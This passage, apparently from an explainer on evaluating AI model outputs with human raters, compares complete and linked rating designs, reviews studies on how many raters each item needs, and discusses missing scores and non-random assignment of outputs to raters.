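Suppose a developer can pay ten raters for 100 judgments each, where a judgment is one rater's set of scores for one output. In a complete design, all ten raters score the same 80 outputs and then repeat 20 of them. In a linked design, all ten score the same 30 outputs and repeat ten of them, and each rater also scores 60 outputs that nobody else sees.

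The errors below are calculated assuming that output quality and rater error each have a standard deviation of 1 and that a typical sensitivity is 1. The calculation also treats the quality of shared outputs as known, which makes the errors slightly too low.

| | Complete design | Linked design |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs | 80 | 630 |
| Typical error in a rater's severity | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Typical error in a rater's sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.16 |
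| Typical error in a rater's repeat error | 16% | 22% |
| Typical error in one output's quality | 0.32 or less | About 0.3 if shared, about 1 if not |
| Typical error in the average quality of a system's outputs | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The complete design suits a developer who wants to study the raters. It fills every cell, so PARAFAC can use all the data. By the rough formula from Community Notes, the reliability of the sensitivity estimates would be 0.74 with the complete design and 0.53 with the linked one. The linked design is better for measuring a system's average quality, because it covers nearly eight times as many outputs. Its 600 unshared outputs add almost no information about the raters' sensitivity, because the only evidence of each output's quality is one person's score.

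The linked design follows the advice in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023). The paper found that if most items get only one rating, errors are smallest when all raters score the same linking set. Errors were smaller still when two people rated every item, but a developer with a fixed budget would then cover far fewer outputs.

Before paying for annotation, the developer can check a design by making up scores for the planned pattern of raters and outputs and running the analysis on them. Winsteps recommends this check. It also recommends starting the real analysis while scores are still being collected, so that if some groups of raters are unconnected, they can still exchange some items.

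### How many raters per item

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) asked how many raters an evaluation needs to tell two AI models apart. They simulated one model that matched human ratings and a second that was identical except for random changes to 30 percent of its responses. The human ratings came from existing datasets. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In a dataset of toxic comments, the comments were grouped into batches of 20, and the same people judged every comment in a batch.

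They compared simulations that tracked raters across items with simulations that drew new raters for each item. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant difference (p < 0.05) and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

| Data and measure | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, most common label | 5,000 judgments, 40 raters | 5,000 judgments, 40 raters |
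| DICES, full spread of labels | 1,000 judgments, 40 raters | 1,000 judgments, 100 raters |
| Toxic comments, most common label | 500 judgments, 1 rater | 2,500 judgments, 1 rater |
| Toxic comments, full spread of labels | 500 judgments, 9 raters | 1,000 judgments, 20 raters |

Treating every rating as independent makes a dataset seem more informative than it is, because one person's bias affects every item that person judges. For toxic comments, accounting for this dependence multiplied the necessary budget by two to five. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five, especially for measures that compare the full spread of opinion.

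The evidence for a particular number is weaker. The best number of raters ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the data and the measure. One rater was best for toxic comments, but that may be because few people had judged each comment in the source data. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results came to resemble those for toxic comments. They also had to draw the same people repeatedly to simulate larger groups. The study compared models, so it doesn't show how many judgments a rater must make before researchers can measure that rater's sensitivity.

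### Missing cells and uneven assignment

Even when a study plans to have several raters judge each item, it may not get them. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, only 60 percent of items reached the target of three raters, which limited the team's use of some planned statistical methods.

If raters differ only in severity, an analyst can sometimes work out a missing score from three others. Suppose rater A gives two outputs a 6 and a 4, and rater B gives the second output a 3. B is a point harsher, so B would probably give the first output a 5. *Discordance Minimization-based Imputation Algorithms for Missing Values in Rating Data* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning repeatedly, and proves that the method can't fill in missing scores between unconnected groups of raters and outputs. Choices between two answers can have similar gaps. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking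 with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) uses other judges' choices to connect sets of items that one judge never compared with each other.

Random assignment can partly replace shared outputs. If two raters each score 100 randomly chosen outputs, the average quality of their outputs should be nearly equal, so a large difference between their average scores must come mostly from severity. With the figures from the budget example, the typical error in this comparison is 0.2 points. The Winsteps documentation suggests the same assumption for exams that have ended up with unconnected groups.

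Without shared outputs or repeats, the spread of a rater's scores can't be used to separate sensitivity from error. If output quality has a standard deviation of 1, a rater with a sensitivity of 2 and an error of 1 produces scores with a standard deviation of 2.24. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 and an error of 2 produces the same spread, although the first rater is far better at telling good outputs from bad.

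Non-random assignment causes different problems depending on how outputs are assigned. If a developer sends the hardest questions to the best raters, and the answers to those questions tend to be worse, those raters will give low scores on average and appear severe. The model can correct this if they score enough outputs that other raters also score. If a third rater is asked for an opinion only when two others disagree, most of the outputs that rater sees will be contested ones, on which anyone would look unreliable. Adding some randomly chosen outputs to the third rater's work would allow a fair comparison.

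Raters who skip outputs they can't judge can appear more sensitive than they are, as can the Community Notes volunteers who rate mostly familiar subjects. No model can easily correct for this, but the developer can record which outputs each rater skipped and require everyone to attempt the outputs shared across raters.
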